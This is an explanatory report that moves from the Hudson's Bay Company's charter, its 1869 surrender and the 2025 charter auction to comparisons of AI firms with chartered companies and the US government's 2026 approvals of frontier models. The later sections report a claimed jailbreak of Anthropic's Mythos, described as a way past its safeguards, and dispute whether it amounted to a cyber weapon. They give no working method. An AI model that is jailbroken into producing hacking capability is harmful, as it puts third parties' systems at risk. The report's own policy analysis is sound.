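The Dictionary of Canadian Biography describes the trial as fair, and the verdict fits that view, since the jury convicted a man who had admitted the facts. It is harder to credit the court with the company's retreat, because the company had won its case but was afraid to use the verdict against 300 armed men who could sell their furs across the border. Trappers at isolated northern posts had no armed crowd behind them and no American buyer nearby, so the trial helped them much less.

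### The select committee of 1857

The company's licence for the lands beyond Rupert's Land would expire in 1859, and the government had to decide whether to renew it. Politicians in Canada were also demanding the western prairies for settlement. In February 1857 the House of Commons appointed a select committee, chaired by the colonial secretary, Henry Labouchere, to examine the company's whole position. Edward Ellice, a large shareholder who had helped to arrange the 1821 merger, was both a member and a witness.

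The committee questioned company officers, explorers, clergymen, soldiers and former settlers.

| Witness | Position | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sir George Simpson | The company's governor in North America | Most of the territory was unfit for farming, and the company treated Indigenous people well |
| Edward Ellice | Shareholder and member of the committee | The company would give up land for settlement on fair terms |
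| William Draper | Chief justice sent by the Canadian government | Canada wanted its boundary settled and room to expand westward |
| Alexander Isbister | Spokesman for the Red River petitioners | The monopoly held back the colony and the people who supplied the furs |

A member of the parliamentary committee read Simpson a passage from his travel book, published ten years earlier, which imagined steamboats and crowded towns along the fertile banks of the Rainy River. Simpson had to admit that he had overstated the case in the book. But his testimony suited the company, which wanted to keep settlers out, so the committee had reason to believe the book over his testimony.

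Indigenous leaders did not testify in person. Peguis, a Saulteaux (Anishinaabe) chief at Red River, had sent a letter to the Aborigines' Protection Society in London, and the committee printed it in an appendix. He wrote that his people had accepted small presents as the first step towards a bargain over land, and that the company and settlers now behaved as if they had bought the land. His complaint challenged the basis of the company's title, but the committee did not address it in its recommendations.

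The report, issued in July 1857, proposed letting Canada annex land suitable for settlement, starting with the Red River and Saskatchewan districts. It recommended ending the company's control of Vancouver Island. Elsewhere, it said the company should keep its exclusive trade because competition would threaten public order, bring more liquor to Indigenous people and lead to the destruction of fur-bearing animals.

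These were serious arguments. Carlos and Lewis's figures for the eighteenth century support the point about animals, and rival traders had certainly used liquor to attract customers. But the committee considered only how competition might harm Indigenous people. It proposed no way for them to challenge the price a sole buyer paid, and it left out their claim to the land. The licence lapsed in 1859, but the charter remained in force because it had no expiry date.

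### A sale without the inhabitants

A group of London financiers bought control of the company in 1863. They were more interested than the fur traders in selling land to settlers, which made a deal with Canada more plausible. The colonies that formed Canada in 1867 had already planned to acquire Rupert's Land, and the British Parliament passed an act in 1868 to allow the transfer. The British government then brokered terms between Canada and the company.

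Canada paid the company £300,000 for Rupert's Land. The company kept its right to trade and land around its trading posts. It could also claim one-twentieth of the "fertile belt", the farmland between the American border and the North Saskatchewan River, as surveyors opened it for settlement over the next fifty years. This share came to about seven million acres and eventually brought in much more than the cash payment. The agreement left any Indigenous claims for compensation to the Canadian government and relieved the company of all responsibility for them.

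| Party | Part in the 1869 terms | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| HBC | Negotiated, with its shareholders' approval | Cash, land and freedom from Indigenous claims |
| Canada | Negotiated | The territory and its public lands |
| People of Red River | None | A province, after armed resistance |
| First Nations and Inuit | None | No share of the payment; many First Nations later signed treaties with Canada |

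The company signed the deed of surrender on 19 November 1869, but by then Canada could not take possession. Surveyors had arrived at Red River before the transfer and begun laying out square lots across the long, narrow farms that ran back from the river. In October, Métis led by the younger Louis Riel stopped the survey. They turned back Canada's new lieutenant governor, William McDougall, at the border and seized the company's main fort. The prime minister, John A. Macdonald, understood the grievance, writing that the inhabitants believed they had been "handed over like a flock of sheep".

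Riel's side formed a provisional government and sent delegates to Ottawa. In March 1870 it executed Thomas Scott, an Ontario settler who had taken up arms against it, which turned much of English-speaking Canada against Riel. The negotiations still produced the Manitoba Act that May. The act created a small province with an elected legislature, protected French and English in its legislature and courts, and set aside 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families. Canada took formal control on 15 July, and Riel fled in August as troops reached the settlement.

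The people of Red River therefore won by force some of what a consultation might have given them. Much of the land promised to Métis children reached them late, and speculators bought a large part of it. In 2013, generations after those children had died, the Supreme Court of Canada declared that the government had failed to carry out the grant with the diligence that the honour of the Crown required.

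First Nations then negotiated with Canada instead of the company. Moore recounts that the Cree and Anishinaabe of southern Manitoba made Treaty 1 in 1871, and that ten more treaties followed over the next fifty years. According to the official texts, First Nations surrendered their land, but their leaders have consistently maintained that they agreed to share it. At the Treaty 4 talks in 1874, a chief named Pasqua pointed to a company officer and said that if the company had sold the land for £300,000, his people wanted the money. Canada's negotiators told him that the company had rights to sell, and his people received none of the money.

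### The charter goes up for sale

The company kept the charter document after 1869 and became a land developer, then a chain of department stores. In March 2025 it filed for protection from its creditors, whom it owed more than C$1 billion. That April a court allowed it to explore auctioning the charter and 4,400 artworks and artefacts. In *AMC Calls for Transparency and Consultation with First Nations regarding Hudson's Bay* (2025), the Assembly of Manitoba Chiefs asked the company to halt the sale of anything linked to First Nations, publish the full catalogue, let First Nations lead a review, and work with them on returning or sharing the objects. It warned that some items might be sacred or stolen. Lawyers for the monitor, the accountant appointed by the court to oversee the case, promised to publish the catalogue.

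Claims about the charter itself were more about who should interpret it than about theft. Phil Fontaine, a former national chief of the Assembly of First Nations, told Moore that the grant was a "land swindle". He thought the Canadian government should have acquired the document and entrusted it to First Nations. Ed Schreyer, a former premier of Manitoba, wondered whether the public already had a right to the charter, because he did not recall any exemption for it when the company lent its records to the province in 1973. The provincial archives found that neither the 1973 agreement nor the 1993 donation mentioned the document.

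Two of Canada's richest families, the Westons and the Thomsons, made competing offers for the Hudson's Bay Company's charter, then bid $18 million for it together. Castanet's *Thomson, Weston families win Hudson's Bay charter auction* reports that nobody bid against them. The families promised to donate the charter immediately to four public institutions and give another $5 million for its care and for education about it.

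An Ontario court approved the sale of the charter that December. The judge noted in his written reasons (Osborne, 2025, *Endorsement*) that, apart from export rules, very little law covered how to dispose of such a document. He had to weigh the creditors' interest in a high price against the charter's importance to Canada and "all of its peoples". The price was well above the independent valuation, and the Assembly of Manitoba Chiefs did not oppose the sale. The money went to the company's creditors. The terms required consultation with First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities but did not make any of them an owner.

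At a ceremony in Winnipeg in June 2026, Ovide Mercredi, another former national chief, responded to the king's grant: "But our lands were not empty, our nations were here" (Bickis, 2026, *HBC Royal Charter welcomed in ceremony at Manitoba Museum*). According to Head Topics' *Hudson's Bay royal charter public consultation launched by four institutions* (2026), the promised consultation opened in November, starting with Indigenous people in five cities from Vancouver to Iqaluit. Participants can advise on how the four institutions display and explain the charter, which the Manitoba Museum plans to exhibit in late 2027.

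## How AI firms came to be compared with chartered companies, up to 2026

By June 2026, writers in several countries were using the English East India Company as a warning about AI firms. The comparison grew out of earlier work on colonialism and digital technology, which was mostly about who took data and labour from whom and less about companies that act as governments.

### From data colonialism to corporate imperialism

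*In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) distinguishes digital colonialism from data colonialism, terms that many writers use interchangeably. Digital colonialism is the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory, mainly by owning infrastructure and knowledge that others depend on. Data colonialism is the taking of data and labour, especially from poorer countries, to build AI and similar systems. Couldry and Mejias, who compared online terms and conditions with a Spanish conquest edict, are the best-known writers on data colonialism.

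*Decolonial AI* (2020) applied this history to AI in particular. It recommends studying specific cases in which present inequality continues a colonial pattern and warns against grand historical narratives of injustice. Some later comparisons with the East India Company still relied on such narratives.

Arun (2024), in *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism*, moved the focus from states to companies. She argues that competition drives firms to look for cheaper labour and new markets. OpenAI, for example, used the contractor Sama to find Kenyan workers to label abusive text for ChatGPT at less than $2 an hour. If one country passes laws to protect such workers, a company can move the work to another. The VOC, by contrast, conquered the Banda Islands to secure a monopoly. This difference matters for remedies because more competition might have helped the Bandanese but could lower data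 labellers' pay further.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* adds an argument about how AI companies justify themselves. *The New Colonialism*, Washington Socialist's review of the book, describes their justification as a "civilizing mission", in which they claim to benefit all of humanity. The Hudson's Bay Company's trading licence similarly gave it a duty to improve Indigenous peoples morally and religiously.

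The EIC had already come up in arguments about social media. Thoughts in Between's *The state vs big tech (1)* discusses an essay by Brendan Mackie that compared the company's state-like powers with Facebook's. In India, The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) accused technology firms of carving the world into digital colonies for the United States and China. Business Today's *‘Bigger than nations’* (2026) reports a similar view from Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, who says communications, commerce and government now depend on digital platforms. Zoho competes with American software firms, so Vembu has a commercial reason to stress the danger of relying on them.

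### Stanger's three routes to power

The political scientist Allison Stanger published "The AI Raj" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025. The Jackpot published an excerpt under the same title. The essay describes the East India Company's 1600 charter as a narrow permission to trade, negotiate and defend commercial interests. Stanger thinks each commercial success then justified giving the company more power, eventually including the power to tax Bengal, so gradually that few people noticed. She believes technology firms are now repeating the process in months.

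Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led for the Trump administration. Its staff first got access to federal payment systems to look for waste. She mentions reports that within weeks they could alter government databases, including Social Security records.

Stanger, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, expects private power to grow in three ways. Firms can capture the systems that control what information people see, weaponize infrastructure that others rely on, or use cryptocurrency to escape public accountability. According to (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*, her examples are Meta, Musk's satellite network Starlink, and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business linked to the Trump Organization. Of these, only Meta develops advanced AI models, and Stanger uses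 it to illustrate control over information.

The EIC's rise was less gradual and less hidden than she suggests. Charles II used an open document to grant the company the right to mint money, and it gained the diwani after two major battles. Parliament held its first inquiry only two years later. DOGE also fits her argument imperfectly, because a president gave Musk's staff their access, which is closer to a ruler delegating his powers than to a company slowly acquiring its own.

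Her point about speed is stronger. Congress can take months to call witnesses and write a report, while a company can change its software overnight. The EIC's overseers learned of events too late because letters from Bengal took so long, whereas a modern committee might learn of a change the same day and still be unable to respond in time. As a remedy, Stanger points to Taiwan, where thousands of citizens have helped form policy through an online platform called Pol.is. This can make consultation faster, but it gives a government no new power to compel a foreign company.

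Stanger (2026) addresses the work of AI developers more directly in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. She argues that citizens increasingly read, deliberate, remember and decide through AI, so the few firms that write its rules are in effect writing a constitution without them. Her argument does not require a company to take over any government office, nor does it depend on the East India Company having ruled Bengal.

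### Mukunda on power as a contest

In mid-2026 Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, wrote a Bloomberg column that appeared in ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). He began with a G7 summit in France, where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sat with national leaders who, in his view, treated them as equals. He argued that investors' valuations of AI companies make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly, which might then be the most powerful company in history. If none does, he argued, they will compete for power with each other and with governments.

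Mukunda uses the East India Company (EIC) to show that a company can have the power of a nation. He calls it the first company-state, but the Dutch East India Company had its own treaties, forts and soldiers from 1602. He also says the EIC answered only to its shareholders and had an army of some 260,000. Dalrymple puts the army at about 200,000 in 1803, so it can have reached Mukunda's figure only in the nineteenth century. By 1803 the government's Board of Control had supervised the company's political business for almost twenty years, even while the company had a huge private army.

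Mukunda's best evidence of political influence is a Democratic primary in New York on which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda thinks politicians will still fear the money. That is plausible, but AI firms and their executives had backed different candidates, much as the East India Company's members of Parliament were divided in 1790.

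He also argues that power is zero-sum, so company leaders who gain influence take it from the people who represent everyone else. Bengal is a poor example of this, because after 1765 the company and the British Treasury both gained, while the nawab and his subjects lost. A government that gains from a company's power has less reason to limit it.

### Dalrymple changes his mind

William Dalrymple was cautious about modern parallels when he published *The Anarchy* in 2019. History News Network's *William Dalrymple’s Case Study* notes that he gave only a few pages to contemporary corporations. He said then that neither Facebook nor Shell "possesses regiments of infantry". In a *New York Times* essay of 28 August 2026, which DT Next reprints, he called this "the innocent conclusion of a more innocent age".

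Dalrymple still accepts that technology firms have no standing armies and have conquered no territory, but he now gives more importance to other kinds of military power. Ukraine's forces relied on Starlink for drones, artillery and communications after Russian attacks destroyed ground networks in 2022. Musk declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly thwarted a naval drone operation. Dalrymple compares this decision with the East India Company's directors deciding whether to fight or befriend a nawab.

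The directors seldom had such direct control because letters took months to reach Calcutta, whereas Musk could affect an operation immediately. But his power was much narrower than the company's. He could withhold a service from Ukrainians, but he could not tax them or put them on trial.

Dalrymple also compares Nvidia's market value of more than $5 trillion with Germany's gross domestic product. This exaggerates the company's size, because a share price reflects all the future profits investors expect, while gross domestic product measures one year's output. His figures on control of bottlenecks are more useful. SpaceX's share of everything sent into orbit rose from below 10 per cent in 2014 to around three-quarters last year. He says the EIC controlled a similar share of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s.

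Dalrymple says the East India Company's original charter authorised it to wage war, while Stanger says the charter covered only trade and defence. The surviving abstract supports Stanger, but anyone who draws a lesson from the charter's narrow wording has to explain why the Crown kept adding to it.

One of Dalrymple's cases makes AI companies look much weaker than the East India Company. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic to let it use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused because it would not permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never publicly applied to an American company. Anthropic sued. Dalrymple observes that the Regulating Act of 1773 tried to restrain a company's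 violence, whereas the Trump administration tried to remove limits that a company had set on the use of its products. State control of a company may therefore do little to protect the people its products affect.

He worries most about the damage that corporate money does at home. The largest technology firms spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 and retained about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Talking Points Memo draws a related parallel with the nabobs, company men who came home from India so rich that many bought seats in Parliament.

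Dalrymple concludes that states can control corporations. He cites the East India Company and China, where the authorities cancelled the stock market listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020 and later fined his company Alibaba $2.75 billion. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* quotes his view that governments still have the tools but lack "the political nerve to use them". The British case is less encouraging, because Parliament ended company rule only after a rebellion in which hundreds of thousands died, and Dalrymple himself says that the economic exploitation of India continued much as before.

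### Dependence as a model

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turns the comparison into a formal model of countries that use foreign AI models but cannot audit them, build their own or refuse them. In its three-stage "Dependency Erosion Pipeline", a country first comes to rely on a company's technology, the company then gains the power to set norms there, and the country finally loses "cognitive sovereignty". For instance, a ministry might build its services on one model and accept the developer's rules about what the model will answer. Over time, its staff could come to depend on the model's answers for their view of the world.

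The paper proposes three remedies.

- **Compute equity:** countries would get fairer access to the processing power that AI requires.
- **Mandatory behavioural transparency:** developers would have to disclose how their models behave.
- **Interoperability with exit guarantees:** customers could move to another supplier without losing the systems they had built.

These are a model and a policy proposal. The abstract contains no measurements of dependence and no example of a country that has passed through all three stages. A fair test would be whether countries that rely on one foreign model adopt the developer's rules more often than similar countries that have alternatives.

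The East India Company is also a weak precedent for the pipeline, because it took power in Bengal by plots and battles, not through Bengal's reliance on it. The Hudson's Bay Company is a better one, because after its 1821 merger, trappers in the northern forests depended on it for ammunition and credit. An exit guarantee would address that kind of dependence, since the trappers' main difficulty was having no other buyer.

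### The charge that safety rules create the monopoly

Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the EIC. Liberal and Loving It's *A 21st Century East India Company* reproduces his 2026 post on X, in which he attacks a paper on AI leadership that he does not name. He says the paper's proposals would let a handful of companies, working with the national security state, decide who gets advanced models and computing power. In his view, phrases such as "dual-use" and "responsible access" give incumbents a moral reason to exclude everyone else.

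Jeffries uses US encryption policy as his precedent. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption on security grounds, which weakened American products and slowed their adoption. Online commerce and secure communications grew rapidly after the policy failed. He thinks limits on chip sales have backfired in a similar way by pushing China to build its own industry.

Jeffries comes closer than Stanger or Dalrymple to describing the legal effect of a charter, which was to keep competitors out. But he treats rules that protect a company and rules that restrict it as the same thing. Elizabeth I gave the EIC a monopoly on English trade with Asia, whereas the chip restrictions, by Jeffries's account, cut American sales in China from the whole market to almost nothing. The US government's export order of June 2026 raises the same question of whom a restriction protects.

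A serious reply to his main charge is that some capabilities may be dangerous enough to justify limiting who holds them, even if the limits help established firms. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites the limits on weapons of mass destruction, which have mostly stayed unused and in the hands of states. Arun wants regulators to identify and restrict "the algorithmic equivalent of DDT", because otherwise companies can sell a harmful product wherever the law is weakest.

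Whether AI is more like encryption or a weapon depends partly on who benefits when it spreads. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that helps attackers more than defenders would be a better candidate for restriction. Even if the danger were real, a restriction could fail because anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them, whereas inspectors can track the materials for a nuclear bomb.

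Even when there are good reasons for limits, someone still has to decide who should enforce them. The select committee of 1857 had reasonable grounds for leaving the HBC its exclusive trade in much of the territory, but it gave trappers no way to challenge the company's prices. Jeffries's complaint is strongest against arrangements like this, where a company both gains from a restriction and decides how to apply it.

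Liberal and Loving It praises the post but prefers other precedents. The number of American car makers fell from hundreds to about five, and electricity suppliers became regulated utilities. If AI follows the same course, a few firms may come to dominate without the help of a charter or any safety rule.

### Whether the company-state label fits

Scholars have tended to qualify the comparison rather than reject it. *Silicon Sovereigns* says that today's technology giants rival the EIC's role but may lack its economic and military power, while their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. Its claim that the EIC controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century is hard to believe, since even Dalrymple's high figure covers only shipping between Europe and Asia. The Ideas Letter welcomes political language that draws attention to authority, land and energy, and considers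 it sensible to look for a term that conveys how startling the reliance on a few American technology companies is.

No frontier AI developer is a company-state as historians define the term. None collects taxes from a population, runs courts over it, or makes war and treaties in its own name, so some writers use looser terms. According to an argument carried by The Living Library, AI firms will gain "pseudo-sovereign status" by filling every role in their own oversight. They would build the systems, fund the safety evidence, staff the advisory bodies and draft the standards. A company could do all of this without governing anyone, so the prediction is better judged as a claim about conflicts of interest.

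### Oil concessions as a rival precedent

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the American and British oil firms that worked in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Those firms operated under concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to land for oil extraction. The paper applies this history to "sovereign AI", the chips, cloud services and models that companies sell to governments as a form of national independence. *'Sovereign AI' is political branding* (Benaich, 2025) gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which is spending $20 billion on a project with OpenAI that relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

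| | EIC in Bengal | Oil concession | "Sovereign AI" contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company gained its position | Grant from an emperor it had defeated | Contract with a government | Contract with a government |
| What it wanted | Tax revenue and goods | Oil in the ground | Customers, and often land and electricity |
| What the ruler or government received | A yearly payment | Royalties under a formula | Data centres, models and training |
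| Why dependence lasted | The company's army and control of revenue | Foreign expertise, and operations the government could not inspect | Foreign chips, software and maintenance |

The oil comparison better explains why a government might willingly sign a contract that leaves it dependent. Aramco, then an American company, called its work in Saudi Arabia a partnership and helped the king present himself as a moderniser. NVIDIA also speaks of partnership. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated royalties with complicated formulas, which let it bargain over payments while keeping more basic questions about control out of the negotiations.

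The experience of oil-producing countries helps explain why formal ownership may not be enough to give a country control. New contracts in the 1970s gave these countries more authority on paper, but many still could not properly examine what the companies did. Local training had mostly taught people to operate a supplier's machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. NVIDIA has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much of such training is useful without one company's products. They point out that NVIDIA's NeMo tools are free to obtain, but using them commercially requires a licence priced per NVIDIA chip.

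The paper acknowledges an important difference between oil companies and AI companies. Oil companies needed a resource in the host country's ground, while AI companies mainly present themselves as supplying one. A government that nationalised its oil fields still had oil to sell, but one that seized a data centre would have buildings and ageing chips, and might lose access to new models. Much of the paper's evidence on AI comes from company blogs and marketing, which show how firms sell sovereignty but not how much control their customers have lost.

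## Government approval of frontier AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government approved the release of particular AI models, or their use by named organisations. This practice developed over a few weeks that summer, after a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models worldwide. No US statute that year required an AI developer to hold a licence, so the phrase "state-licensed AI developer" can mislead.

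### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models like Mythos. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing a model with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

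The order also ruled out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That promise applied only to this section, and another section preserved the powers that agencies already had by law. Ten days later, Commerce turned to export law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls what followed the order a stark contradiction of the promise, but Commerce's move went against the order's spirit more than its wording.

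### The letter of 12 June

Export controls limit what US companies may send abroad, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of them. BIS usually publishes its rules, but it can also use an is-informed letter to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for a named item, with immediate effect. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. NVIDIA received one in 2025.

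Shortly after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. This covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everybody within hours.

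The letter did not explain the danger, and the two sides later gave different accounts of it. An administration official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had found a way past the model's safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It also quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying the method made a cyber weapon operable.

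Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the method consisted only of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It says this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had seen the findings and thought the testers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI".

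The official's reason for a delay depends on Anthropic's models being more dangerous than others on the market. It is weaker if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Anthropic was also still fighting the Pentagon in court over the "supply chain risk" label. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order, which made it harder to believe that the decision was purely technical.

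Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July. When a member asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government made its own assessments of frontier models through Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter, because only licence applications need their review. An application to export one item can therefore get more scrutiny than a decision to control a product worldwide.

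### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

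Both grounds require an export. Under the "deemed exports" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule probably covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Ordinary users never see the weights; they send questions to a model running on a distant server and get answers back.

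The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this exchange releases any technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone does not count as a release. Mayer Brown says that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that those opinions were still on BIS's website.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal the model itself. In distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule exempts object code even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

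Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. But in its letter, Commerce restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

The order's breadth is even harder to justify. The regulation on military intelligence applies to a short list of countries, whereas the licence requirement applied to users from Canada as much as to those from China. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take this as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. Legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, so BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence than the bill.

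Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left a court with little reason to rule on that argument. Commerce could still claim the same powers over another developer.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), this letter let organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Everyone else still had to wait for access to Mythos 5, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

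On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated the risks the two models now presented and withdrawn the controls on both. It is unclear what Anthropic had changed. The letter of 26 June recorded the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but gave no details. The government may therefore have gained some influence over later releases in return for lifting the controls, but neither side has published the terms.

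Other developers were dealing with the government at the same time. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users it was "bad news". The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it and the administration worked out a repeatable process.

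### Why critics call this licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued for the term "de facto licensing" both in the center's article and in Lawfare, a legal publication. The center says experts across the political spectrum have described the system the same way.

Conner argues that the administration was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early, and when the public could have it. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licensing system. OpenAI agreed to the government's request in June, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that turned one down. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. His main concern is discretion without rules. He gives the hypothetical example of a president who, before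 an election, secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuses it to the other.

The administration still calls the process voluntary. At the July hearing, Kessler pointed to the June order as the current framework and said he expected more rules on releases. But when a member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. His reply is some of the best evidence for Conner's view because it comes from an official who could use those tools.

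The label "state-licensed" seems fair for Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, though two companies and a few weeks are not much evidence of a permanent system. The approvals also didn't give the companies security, which is one of the main benefits of a licence. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says the government reviewed and cleared an Anthropic model before launch, then shut it down within 24 hours of a company's complaint. CEPA presents this as a warning to allied governments that rely on American models. Anthropic says only that it had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others.

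### The unpublished review framework

The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline, then briefed companies on it but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme it had not seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the framework were large ones, and that most developers of open-source models had not read it. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

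Five Democratic senators had asked the administration more specific questions on 3 August, in a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) released. They asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, which laws officials would rely on, and whether a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked about changes that officials had requested informally while an export restriction was a possible penalty. The senators thought unpredictable rules would push customers towards Chinese models, and requested a reply within 30 days.

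The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the government was treating similar models alike.

They also had less information about the government's technical work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Kessler had credited with assessing models, stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the center more influence and money, while critics feared politics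 would affect its findings.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September the president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term the president now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The accord covers how companies check themselves, and it gives the government no role in deciding when they can release a model.

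Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December, and CNA (2026) carried the dates that the White House announced afterwards.

| Control in the accord | What it should do | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
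| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no legal force or penalties and that no federal agency supervises it. Kumari's *US AI accord* observes that it doesn't set a common test or provide for a government-appointed auditor. Two companies could therefore both meet the December deadline with audits of very different quality.

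The accord still has some value. Reporters, shareholders and legislators can check whether companies meet its dates, and a company that misses them will have broken a public promise. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff, one of the five who wrote in August, rejected the voluntary approach on 8 October. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he argues that the profit motive is too strong and that a company more careful than its rivals risks falling behind. He wants federal "protocols and monitors" that follow frontier models during development.

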